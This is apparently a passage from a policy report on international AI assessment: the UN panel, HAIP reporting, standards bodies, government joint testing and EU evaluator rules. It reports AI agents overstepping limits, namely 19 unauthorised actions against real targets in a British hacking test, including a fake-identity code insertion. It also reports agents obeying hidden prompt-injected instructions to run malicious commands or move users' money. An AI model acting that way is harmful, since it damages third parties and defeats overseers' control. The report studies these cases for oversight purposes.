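
### Overlap with European Union rules

Many of the companies that file HAIP reports must also comply with the EU's AI Act, and some have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with both. It found that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the rules, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. About 46% of the whole questionnaire (0.8 × 0.58) therefore aligns at least partly with the EU rules.

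The overlap should still save companies some work. A developer that has gathered evidence of its testing for the EU can reuse much of it in a HAIP report, which is public and lets customers outside Europe read about the developer's practices. But the OECD states that taking part is not equivalent to complying with any other framework, so a developer cannot meet its duties to European regulators just by giving them its HAIP report.

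### The dispute over ranking

Scoring the answers is an obvious next step if they follow a common format. Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 participating companies, seven Japanese and four American. In June 2025 they presented criteria and a sample ranking to companies, officials and academics at a meeting in Tokyo, where some attendees objected strongly.

Their main concern was that a ranking would discourage companies from taking part in a voluntary scheme. The OECD's summary of the first round adds that it could penalise honesty. For example, two developers might each find ten ways around a model's safeguards and fix eight. If one reports all of this and the other writes only that it carries out rigorous red-teaming, a careless scorer might mark down the first for its two open flaws. Ema and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops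 being reliable once people aim at it. Companies might learn to write high-scoring reports without managing risk any better. A single scale would also treat a small consultancy and a developer of the largest models as if they faced the same risks.

These are reasonable worries, but they come largely from the companies that would receive the scores. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. They also note that a company with unusually good practices gains little from reporting if outsiders cannot see that it is better than its peers. Salesforce, a business software company, sees the framework as a way to make transparency a competitive advantage, according to the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. That seems to require that customers can compare companies.

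Outsiders already score developers in related ways. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The researchers work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that was also one of the 17 organisations behind the first HAIP questionnaire. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 52%. This is probably the most useful figure in the study, because it shows how much a company could improve just by copying its rivals, which is much harder to see in an unscored collection of reports.

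The study is subject to Goodhart's law, since it grades what companies have written, and a developer could raise its score by writing a better document. But it shows that a scorer can publish detailed criteria instead of only a ranking. Stanford CRFM, a university research centre, takes a similar approach in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores disclosures item by item and, for the item on how Anthropic acquires training data, quotes the passage behind the score. A company that disagrees can then dispute a particular point.

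The participants are right to oppose a single league table that includes both OpenAI and a Korean school, because it would be fairly meaningless. They have a much weaker case against scoring developers of similar models item by item. The OECD would not have to do the scoring itself, because the reports are public and anyone can grade them. It could make grading easier by letting readers filter reports by size and type of organisation, as Bogen and colleagues recommend.

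### Saying which claims outsiders have audited

Bogen and colleagues also propose that reports show which parts an independent auditor has examined, who did the work, when, and what they found. Readers could then tell an audited claim from an unaudited one without anyone having to score the reports.

The change would require little extra work, because it would not require any new audits. The OECD's staff already check that links work, and could also check that a cited audit exists. Ema and colleagues suggest that external audits might belong in a scheme separate from HAIP. This is compatible with the proposal, because the audits could take place elsewhere and the company would only record them in its report.

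Much would depend on how the OECD worded the question. If a developer could tick a single box marked "independently audited", readers might assume that outsiders had examined its tests for help with biological weapons when a firm had audited only its privacy procedures. The developer would therefore need to state which of its answers had been independently audited. A developer might also commission three audits and mention only the most favourable, unless the OECD required it to list them all. Some findings would appear only in outline, because HAIP reports must not contain confidential information.

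The Center for Democracy and Technology helped produce the proposal. Its later paper, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns more generally that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". One example would be a favourable audit by a firm that gets most of its income from the developer. The proposed disclosure would not prevent this, because nobody would check the auditor's competence or independence. But once the firm's name was public, a customer or regulator could at least look into who owned it and which other developers it worked for.

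## The UN scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and the proposed risk management framework

The Hiroshima framework shuts out developers in China and in many developing countries. All these countries belong to the UN, which has set up two bodies on AI since 2025. A scientific panel reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together once a year to discuss it. Neither body can test a model or make a binding rule. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks.

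### From advisory body to resolution

In October 2023 Guterres appointed 39 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended seven measures, including an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year and a global fund for countries with few AI resources. They did not recommend an agency with powers to monitor developers and enforce rules, though they thought states might need one if the risks became more serious.

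In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which governments took up the first two ideas. The Compact committed them to creating a panel and a dialogue but left the details to negotiations that lasted almost a year. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325, which set the terms for both. By then the proposed twice-yearly dialogue had become an annual one.

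Under the resolution, the panel is to write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and may publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

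The panel synthesises existing research and does not run its own tests on models. It must also avoid prescribing policy, so it can report that no independent party has tested a model but cannot recommend that governments require such a test. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may address military uses of AI. Civilian and military uses may be hard to separate in practice, since a model that can find flaws in hospital software can probably also find them in military software.

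Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners use the Global Dialogue to share experience and discuss cooperation. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, but governments don't have to act on the summary.

### How states voted

The Assembly adopted the August 2025 resolution without a vote. On 12 February 2026 it voted on the appointment of the panel's 40 members, with 117 states in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstaining (Tunisia and Ukraine), according to the South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

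American diplomats told the Assembly that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. China voted for the panel, and its diplomats have repeatedly called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. China gives up fairly little by taking this position while the UN has no power to inspect a Chinese developer.

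American opposition has done the panel limited harm, because the panel works mainly from published research and American scientists can serve on it whatever their government thinks. The opposition would be a much bigger problem for any scheme that needed American companies to open their models to outside assessors.

### What the panel found about testing

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), developers largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Without the standardised testing by independent third parties that aircraft and drugs undergo, the public has to rely largely on "developer goodwill". Some developers have held back models that crossed a risk threshold, but they set the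 thresholds themselves and nobody outside the companies verifies the results. The panel describes the institutions that could provide independent assessments as "embryonic", and finds that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

This is not a fully independent confirmation, because the panel cites the International AI Safety Report for its point about goodwill, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, also led that report. The panel's main contribution is that 40 people from 37 countries put their names to the finding, though none had to endorse every sentence.

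The panel also sets out options for better testing. One is to give a model realistic tasks in a changing environment, so that it cannot just repeat memorised answers. This costs more than a question-and-answer test, and few organisations have paid for it. Another is to look inside the model. Researchers can train a small program on a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether the model is being honest. An assessor who can only type questions into a chat window cannot use this method, so for closed models it depends on the developer granting deeper access. A third option is to track what happens after release through usage data and incident reports. This works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer being able to monitor them. Nobody can withdraw such a model after release, so the assessment before release matters more.

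The panel says that assessors should examine the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, not just the model. If this is right, mutual recognition can cover only part of an assessment. Country C could accept country A's tests of a model's general abilities, but A's assessors would not have examined the hospital system in C that connects the model to patients' records.

The findings on safeguards are also worrying. In one study, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents would read, and the agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Human oversight is a common answer to such problems, but the panel notes that nobody has turned it into a requirement an assessor could measure. Such a requirement could specify, for example, how quickly a person must be able to stop an agent and which of its actions they must be able to reverse.

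At the launch, a journalist from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role and would politicise its work, according to the United Nations transcript. Ressa added that staying out of policy kept the report usable in both Washington and Beijing. But the panel does not stay out of policy entirely, since it calls a UN-based platform for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option".

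### Testing in local languages

In November 2026 the panel published a brief on how countries can build AI capacity. It found that models perform substantially worse in many under-represented languages and that their safety protections are easier to bypass in some of them, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network, UNIN. The panel suggests that countries develop sets of test questions with native speakers, which they could do without building a leading model of their own. The panel also wants effective guardrails on the most advanced models before and during their use, as quoted in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

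The preliminary report gives examples of errors that such tests might catch. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with at least seven million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and told patients they had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics. An assessor in California testing the same software in English would have had no reason to notice these errors.

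A health ministry could ask nurses to write medical questions in the local language and have doctors mark a chatbot's answers. If 1% of the chatbot's answers are dangerous, there is a 37% chance that 100 questions will turn up none (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 questions, the chance falls to about 5%. The ministry can therefore learn a good deal at modest cost if the questions resemble what patients ask. It would have to repeat the exercise when the developer changes the model, and it could not tell whether the model would help someone make a weapon, which takes rarer expertise to test.

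### Comparison with the climate panel

The obvious model for the AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate science for governments since 1988. Both bodies synthesise existing research and avoid prescribing policy, but they work very differently.

| | IPCC | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments | 40 individuals |
| Authors | Hundreds of scientists, many of them nominated by governments | The members, with a small drafting staff |
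| Approval | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line | Members reach a broad consensus, with no government approval |
| Main assessments | Every six or seven years | Every year |

Line-by-line approval is slow and can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it later. The United States gave no such approval to the AI panel's report, so it can ignore the report without contradicting itself. But if governments had needed to approve the text, any of them could have tried to remove the sentence about goodwill to protect its own companies.

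Governments argued over this choice when they negotiated the resolution. Tony Oweke, who had represented the bloc of developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a greater role in nominations. Oweke also points out that the IPCC's long cycle leaves time for extensive review of its drafts, and that the AI panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

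The IPCC's timetable would have been too slow for the AI panel. An estimate of sea-level rise is still useful after six years, but an AI assessment that old would predate ChatGPT. Even the panel's annual cycle may be too slow. Its July report cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November, METR, an independent laboratory, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Before the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested that working groups publish every six months, with extra reports on urgent topics. The panel's briefs partly follow this suggestion.

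Ressa said that the panel wrote its first report in about a month and a half, which left little time for outsiders to review it. She also described the findings as a minimum, because 40 people from very different backgrounds had to agree on them. A government should probably treat the report as a sound guide to what experts broadly accept and use other sources for early warnings.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has not made clear how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the drafting staff answer to the panel on matters of substance. But the panel depends on donors, who so far include Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic fund.

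### The first Global Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. The United Nations (2026) lists four themes: "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", AI's opportunities and implications, the gaps between countries, and human rights. A government and an outside participant were to co-chair each thematic session, and experts were to give short introductions before governments spoke.

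The Dialogue produced priorities on safety but little that an assessor could use, which is unsurprising for a two-day meeting with four themes and no power to make decisions. According to the IISD, a think tank that reports on UN meetings, Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as the priorities, and participants stressed that cooperation should rest on science. Four months later, Guterres was still asking governments to agree on common ways of evaluating risks, so the Dialogue had evidently not settled any.

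It did bring in countries that rarely take part in such talks. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, since every UNESCO member adopted that agency's recommendation on AI in 2021. But the number is close to one in the panel's report, which says that UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counted 118 countries outside the major discussions on governing AI.

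### The framework proposed in Bridgetown

By the autumn of 2026 AI had become a standard subject for heads of government. At that year's General Assembly 135 leaders raised concerns about it, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, the Barbadian capital. There Guterres called for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" with six elements, which allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists:

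1. Shared safety measures. Governments would agree on things that every developer of advanced AI should do. Because developers' own safety frameworks differ so much, governments would have to decide which measures to require.

2. Common approaches to testing. Guterres spoke of comparable evaluations and common terms, as 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, reports for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Comparable tests are easier to agree on than identical ones. Assessors in two countries could use different tasks and still record their methods in the same way.

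3. Clear safeguards and standards. A test result needs something to be measured against, such as how often a safeguard may fail before a model counts as unsafe. This is likely to be the hardest point to negotiate, because a strict limit could keep a country's leading product off the market.

4. Basic transparency requirements. Guterres wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If an agent tried to delete a bank's records and a filter stopped it, for instance, other banks would benefit from knowing. The bank and the developer would both have reasons to keep quiet.

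5. Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Developers would have to let outsiders in. The assessors could be a UN body, national institutes or private firms.

6. Support for every country to put the other elements into practice. To narrow the gap between countries, Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. He also hoped that the summit would make it easier for governments to check that AI systems are safe in local conditions.

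These elements include independent assessors, which answers only part of one of the five questions about any assessment scheme. They leave open who would write the standard, who would check the assessors, whether one country must accept another's results, and what would happen to a developer or a state that fell short. Guterres asked governments to begin discussions on the framework, so he may have left these gaps on purpose, because a more detailed plan would have given opponents more to reject.

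The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which, Xinhua reports, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants separately called for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, and for shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. The chips would also help countries test models, since a country without them can run only a few evaluations on the open-weight models it downloads.

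The next day Guterres repeated the main points to the Security Council. He asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, and that AI companies should face the same standard. The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto any binding measure. This meeting was also an open debate, not a negotiation.

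### Legitimacy, speed and leverage

Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. This is a strong argument, though not a complete one. Most countries buy AI from abroad and have no say in the rules that govern how developers test it. At the summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said yes when an interviewer asked whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. Barbados does not belong to the OECD or the G7, which could write rules on these questions.

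Broad membership also slows the UN down. Governments committed themselves to a scientific panel in September 2024 and received its preliminary report 21 months later, even though the panel only had to review evidence. Guterres wants a framework that affects powerful companies in roughly half that time. Only one meeting of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, falls before his deadline. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor could quietly drop the deadline. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes his departure as coming at a critical moment for governing the technology.

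The UN is also short of technical staff and money. The panel has distinguished scientists, but they work on it part-time and have no right to examine a company's unreleased models. Guterres conceded in Bridgetown that institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are not adequately equipped for the shift of power to a few companies. In July he complained that some members had not paid their contributions, and that UN rules had required the organisation to return this money as unspent funds even though it had never received it. The UN would therefore struggle to hire people whom AI developers also want.

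The most serious doubt is whether the UN has enough leverage to make a framework work. It cannot fine a company or keep its product off the market, and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against even a panel that only reviews research. A framework could still work through the countries that buy AI. Mottley wants the power to switch off a model to be a condition of sale, and French President Emmanuel Macron argued in a message to the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI safety, to gain access to markets.

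A small country can't do much with this idea alone. Suppose a developer earns $500,000 a year in each of 20 small countries, and assessing one release costs $1 million, as in the earlier example. If one of these countries demands its own assessment, the developer would save money by leaving. If all 20 agree to accept the same assessment, the developer pays $4 million a year for four releases to keep $10 million in annual income, so it has a good reason to comply. The UN is a natural place to form such a group, and the countries would not need consent from the US or Chinese government. But threatening to refuse a sale does little to restrict open-weight models, which people can download without buying anything.

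## Shared test methods: technical standards and joint testing by governments

A group of small countries could accept the same assessment only if they first agreed on how to carry it out. They would not have to invent the methods themselves, because three international organisations write technical standards that any country can adopt, and a network of ten governments runs joint tests of AI models to find out which methods work.

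### How ISO, IEC and ITU write standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental organisations whose members are national standards bodies, one per country. Some of these bodies are private, as in the United States, and others are part of the government, as in China. A joint subcommittee, SC 42, has worked on AI since 2017. The American and Chinese bodies both have full votes on it, so it includes the two countries that develop most of the leading models. China is not a member of the OECD.

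A national body proposes a standard and, if enough others agree, a working group of experts drafts it. The national bodies nominate the experts, many of whom work for technology companies. After rounds of comments, the draft goes to a vote, with one vote per country. At least two-thirds of the votes from the subcommittee's participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against. If the only voters were 30 participating members, a draft with 22 votes for and eight against would meet the first condition (73% for) but fail the second (27% against). A fairly small minority can therefore hold up a draft until the group deals with its objections. A standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication.

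ITU has 194 member states, and companies and universities can pay to join and help draft standards. Most of its technical standards go through a fast procedure. Writing the text may take years, but once a study group considers it ready, members have four weeks to comment, and approval can follow within about two months if nobody seriously objects. Standards that affect regulation or policy go through a slower procedure in which only governments decide. A standard for assessing AI models before release would probably have to use the slower procedure.

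### What the AI management standards cover

The best-known AI standards from ISO and IEC concern how organisations manage AI.

| Standard | Date | Subject | Use in certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | An organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits for AI | A company can obtain a certificate for its management system |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | May 2025 | How to assess an AI system's effects on people and society | None, because it contains guidance and no requirements |
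| ISO/IEC 42006 | July 2025 | The competence and conduct of the bodies that audit companies against 42001 | Accreditation bodies use it to check the auditors |

A company that wants a 42001 certificate pays a certification body to examine its records, interview its staff and check that it follows its own procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a follow-up audit each year. With 42006, the scheme handles oversight of the assessors better than most AI initiatives do.

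But no certificate under these standards shows that a model is safe. ITU classes 42001 as a management-system standard, and the company decides which activities the certificate covers and how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer documents that its model may answer up to 5% of requests for help with malware, measures a rate of 4% and releases the model. An auditor could find the paperwork in good order, even though a regulator might have banned the model. Similarly, a company could follow 42005, conclude that its system will harm people, and still be free to sell it.

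The certificate does have some value, because a company where nobody was responsible for AI risk would not get one. Anthropic's certificate, obtained in January 2025, is evidence about how the company is run, but a customer who wants to know how often Claude gives dangerous advice would need test results. ITU compares such customers to a car buyer who asks about speed, safety and running costs, and whose dealer replies, without giving figures, that the car is very fast, very cheap to run and fully certified. ISO and IEC have begun a separate series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119, which is closer to what an assessor needs.

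### How trade law gives a voluntary standard force

ISO standards are voluntary, but a government that ignores one may breach trade law. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members that regulate a product must use the relevant international standard as a basis for their rules, unless it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to meet a legitimate aim such as safety. A government that follows the standard gets some protection, because other members must presume that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Members must also accept test results from other countries whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance.

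The clearest example involves the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of voluntary food standards that governments write through a commission of two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters. Peru exported a related Pacific fish, which the Codex standard allowed sellers to call sardines if they added a qualifier, such as the country of origin. Peru complained to the WTO, whose Appellate Body ruled in 2002 that the EU should have used the Codex standard as a basis for its rule. The EU changed the rule the following year.

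This legal effect gives governments more reason to fight over what a standard contains. In 1995, the year the WTO was founded, the Codex commission approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The United States then relied on those limits when it challenged the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef under a separate WTO agreement on food safety.

An ISO test for AI could gain force in the same way. If ISO adopted a method for testing whether a talking toy gives children dangerous instructions, WTO members that regulate such toys would have to use it or be ready to justify a different one. But the agreement covers only goods. A chatbot used over the internet would probably count as a service, so the duty to follow international standards would not apply. Enforcement has also weakened. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the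 United States objected to new appointments. A government that loses a case can therefore leave it unresolved by appealing.

In a 2012 case about labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a standard counts as international only if the organization behind it is open to all WTO members. Test methods from a group limited to ten governments would probably not qualify unless ISO, IEC or ITU adopted them.

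### The AI standards exchange

Companies and regulators first have to find existing standards. The UN advisory body that proposed the scientific panel also recommended an AI standards exchange, which would bring together standards organisations, companies, civil society and scientists. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI, discuss their quality, and identify gaps.

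ITU worked with ISO and IEC to build a register of AI standards, the AI Standards Exchange Database, which opened in July 2025. The three organisations held an AI standards summit in Seoul that December. ITU has also organised an open dialogue on how to test AI. The OECD has a similar catalogue of tools and metrics, which now includes entries from the AI Standards Hub, a British project (*AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*).

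Listing test methods in a database is easier than comparing them. If a database lists two ways of measuring whether a model resists manipulation, a regulator still does not know which is better or whether their results are interchangeable. Someone would have to run both on the same models and publish a judgement, which could embarrass the organisation that wrote the weaker one.

### The network of government institutes

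Government institutes are better placed to make such comparisons because they have technical staff and some access to models. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

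The network changed its purpose along with its name, and has refocused on the science behind evaluation, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The American government had already removed "safety" from the name of its institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, states that CAISI will use the network to advocate for "U.S. interests" and "gold-standard measurement science". The narrower purpose may have helped keep the United States in the network, since a government that opposes global regulation of AI can still want accurate tests.

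The network has published three joint testing exercises.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore and United Kingdom |
| Subject | General knowledge, invented answers and ability in several languages | Safeguards against harmful requests in ten languages | AI agents: fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and hacking |
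| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Two open-weight models | A mix of open-weight and closed models |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second exercise, in which the institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The languages included English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili, and the prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards.

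The third exercise best shows how much the assessors had to agree on. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks, most of them adapted from public benchmarks. Some tasks asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was ambiguous, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which included a password.

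The institutes translated the tasks into eight languages and wrote simulated tools, so an agent could try to send money without moving any real funds. They chose this over having a language model imitate the tools because the model's replies would have varied from run to run, making it harder to compare results across languages. Singapore then tested two agents on the tasks. Two other models judged the results, and human annotators checked them.

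The participating institutes had different roles. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each of the ten members did in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. In the third, France and South Korea also ran their own variations of the tests, according to Seah and colleagues. Kenya went from annotating answers to writing ten of the fraud tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model. Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 12 African evaluation projects. Researchers who designed a test but did not control the computing power, funding or access to models never achieved more than partial independence. A shared method would let Kenya understand a report from Singapore, but Kenya would also need computing power and access to the model to check it.

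### Why the same test gives different results

Two laboratories can get different results by chance alone. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of the 79 fraud tasks. If two laboratories follow identical instructions and run each task once, their pass rates will differ by at least ten percentage points more than a fifth of the time. A sensible standard would therefore require laboratories to repeat their runs and report a margin of error.

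*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says that prompt formats, model settings and the test environment are all part of what an evaluation measures, so an agent may fail because the test software is broken. The report on the third exercise has separate appendices on changes to the prompt and on bugs in the virtual machines used for the hacking tests.

The laboratories must also agree on what counts as a pass. When an innocent task contained a hidden instruction, the network failed both agents that obeyed the instruction and those that refused the whole task. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 such tasks safely, refuses 25 and obeys the hidden instruction in 15. It scores 60% under the network's rule, but an assessor who cared only about preventing harm would give it 85%. Both rules are reasonable. A bank might prefer the first because an assistant that keeps refusing ordinary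 work is not much use, while a security agency might prefer the second.

Automated judges are another source of error. Adan and colleagues report that the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One of the two judges in the third exercise officially supported only English. If an agent behaves unsafely in 20 of 100 tasks in both English and Telugu, and the judge misses two of these cases in English but ten in Telugu, the agent will appear unsafe in 18 tasks in English but only 10 in Telugu. Human annotators were meant to catch such mistakes, but they could see the judges' verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree. The true error rates could therefore be higher than the measured ones.

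Guidelines also need to cover how to run tests safely. In July 2026, agents in a British hacking test took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project using fake identities, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute found no resulting harm, but it had given the agents open internet access without monitoring designed for watching the test live. A country that copied only the institute's scoring rules could repeat the mistake.

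### Methods before thresholds

Tiedrich's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published in July 2026, starts from the need to balance standardisation with customisation. For example, every assessor could record the number of attempts in the same way, while a hospital adds its own questions about medicines. Tiedrich also recommends testing throughout the life of an AI system, and adapting tests to the technology, the setting and each company's place in the supply chain. To support this testing, the roadmap calls for qualified examiners, clear reports and protection for companies' confidential information. Tiedrich expects that countries may differ on whether to make tests compulsory, even when the tests are mature.

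Companies that use AI also want common test methods. In a Singaporean pilot, firms had outside specialists test their AI applications. Participants asked for industry standards on what to test and how, and for a way to accredit the testing, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025).

Formal standards are arguably too slow for AI. A developer that updates its model four times a year would release 12 versions in the three years it takes to develop an ISO standard. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. ITU accepts that formal standards suit problems already well understood, and noted in 2025 that the main protocols for connecting AI agents had been developed outside any formal standards organisation. To shorten the delay, it uses focus groups that study a subject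 before formal drafting begins.

The other objection is that industry has too much influence. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that the same competitive pressures shape both AI models and the tests outsiders use to check them. Standards committees are vulnerable to this because a large company can pay an employee to attend meetings for three years, while a consumer group or a small country's health ministry often cannot afford to.

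One reply is that countries can standardise test methods before they agree on thresholds. Two governments can measure drivers' blood alcohol in the same way and still set different legal limits. Likewise, if a model fails 1% of safety tasks in a common test, a country that allows a 2% failure rate can approve it and a country that allows 0.5% can refuse it, without either paying for a second test.

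Putting reporting requirements in a standard and leaving the test tasks to the institutes is a good answer to the complaint about speed. The standard could require assessors to report the model version, the number of attempts, the tools available, the state of the safeguards and how they checked the judge. Those requirements would probably still make sense in 2029, and the institutes could replace the tasks every few months without another international vote.

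The threshold still affects the test method, because a stricter limit on failures requires a larger test. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 2% of the time, an assessor needs about 150 varied tasks with no failures. For a limit of 0.5%, the assessor needs about 600. The 158 tasks in the third exercise would be enough for a country with a 2% limit but far too few for one with a 0.5% limit.

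The reply answers the complaint about industry less well, because whoever designs a test also decides which harms it can detect. A committee dominated by developers could leave out tasks that their models tend to fail, without ever having to argue about a pass mark. Government institutes could limit this by trying draft methods on several companies' models and publishing what the drafts miss. They would need to do this before the vote on the standard, because a government that later wanted a stricter test for a product might have to defend it at the WTO.

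## European Union criteria for external evaluators and the national rules around them

Countries that share a test method also have to agree on who is fit to use it. The EU is working on criteria for external evaluators, and Illinois has passed a law that will require large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028. Many other governments do not legally require developers to evaluate their models.

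### When the EU code requires outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce the risks. While experts were drafting the code of practice, industry lobbyists argued that the Act allows either internal or external testing.

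Among companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Before release, they must assess four main dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In addition to running their own tests, they must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*).

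The developer has to give these evaluators four things, which the Future of Life Institute summarises:

1. Access to the model. This can include its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
2. Information, such as relevant training data and the results of earlier evaluations.
3. Time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks.
4. Other resources, including computing power and engineers' help.

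The developer also may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and results without their permission, because it could use them to train the model to pass the test.

A developer can skip external evaluation for a risk in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, which can miss dangerous abilities. The second is when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite a reasonable effort. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

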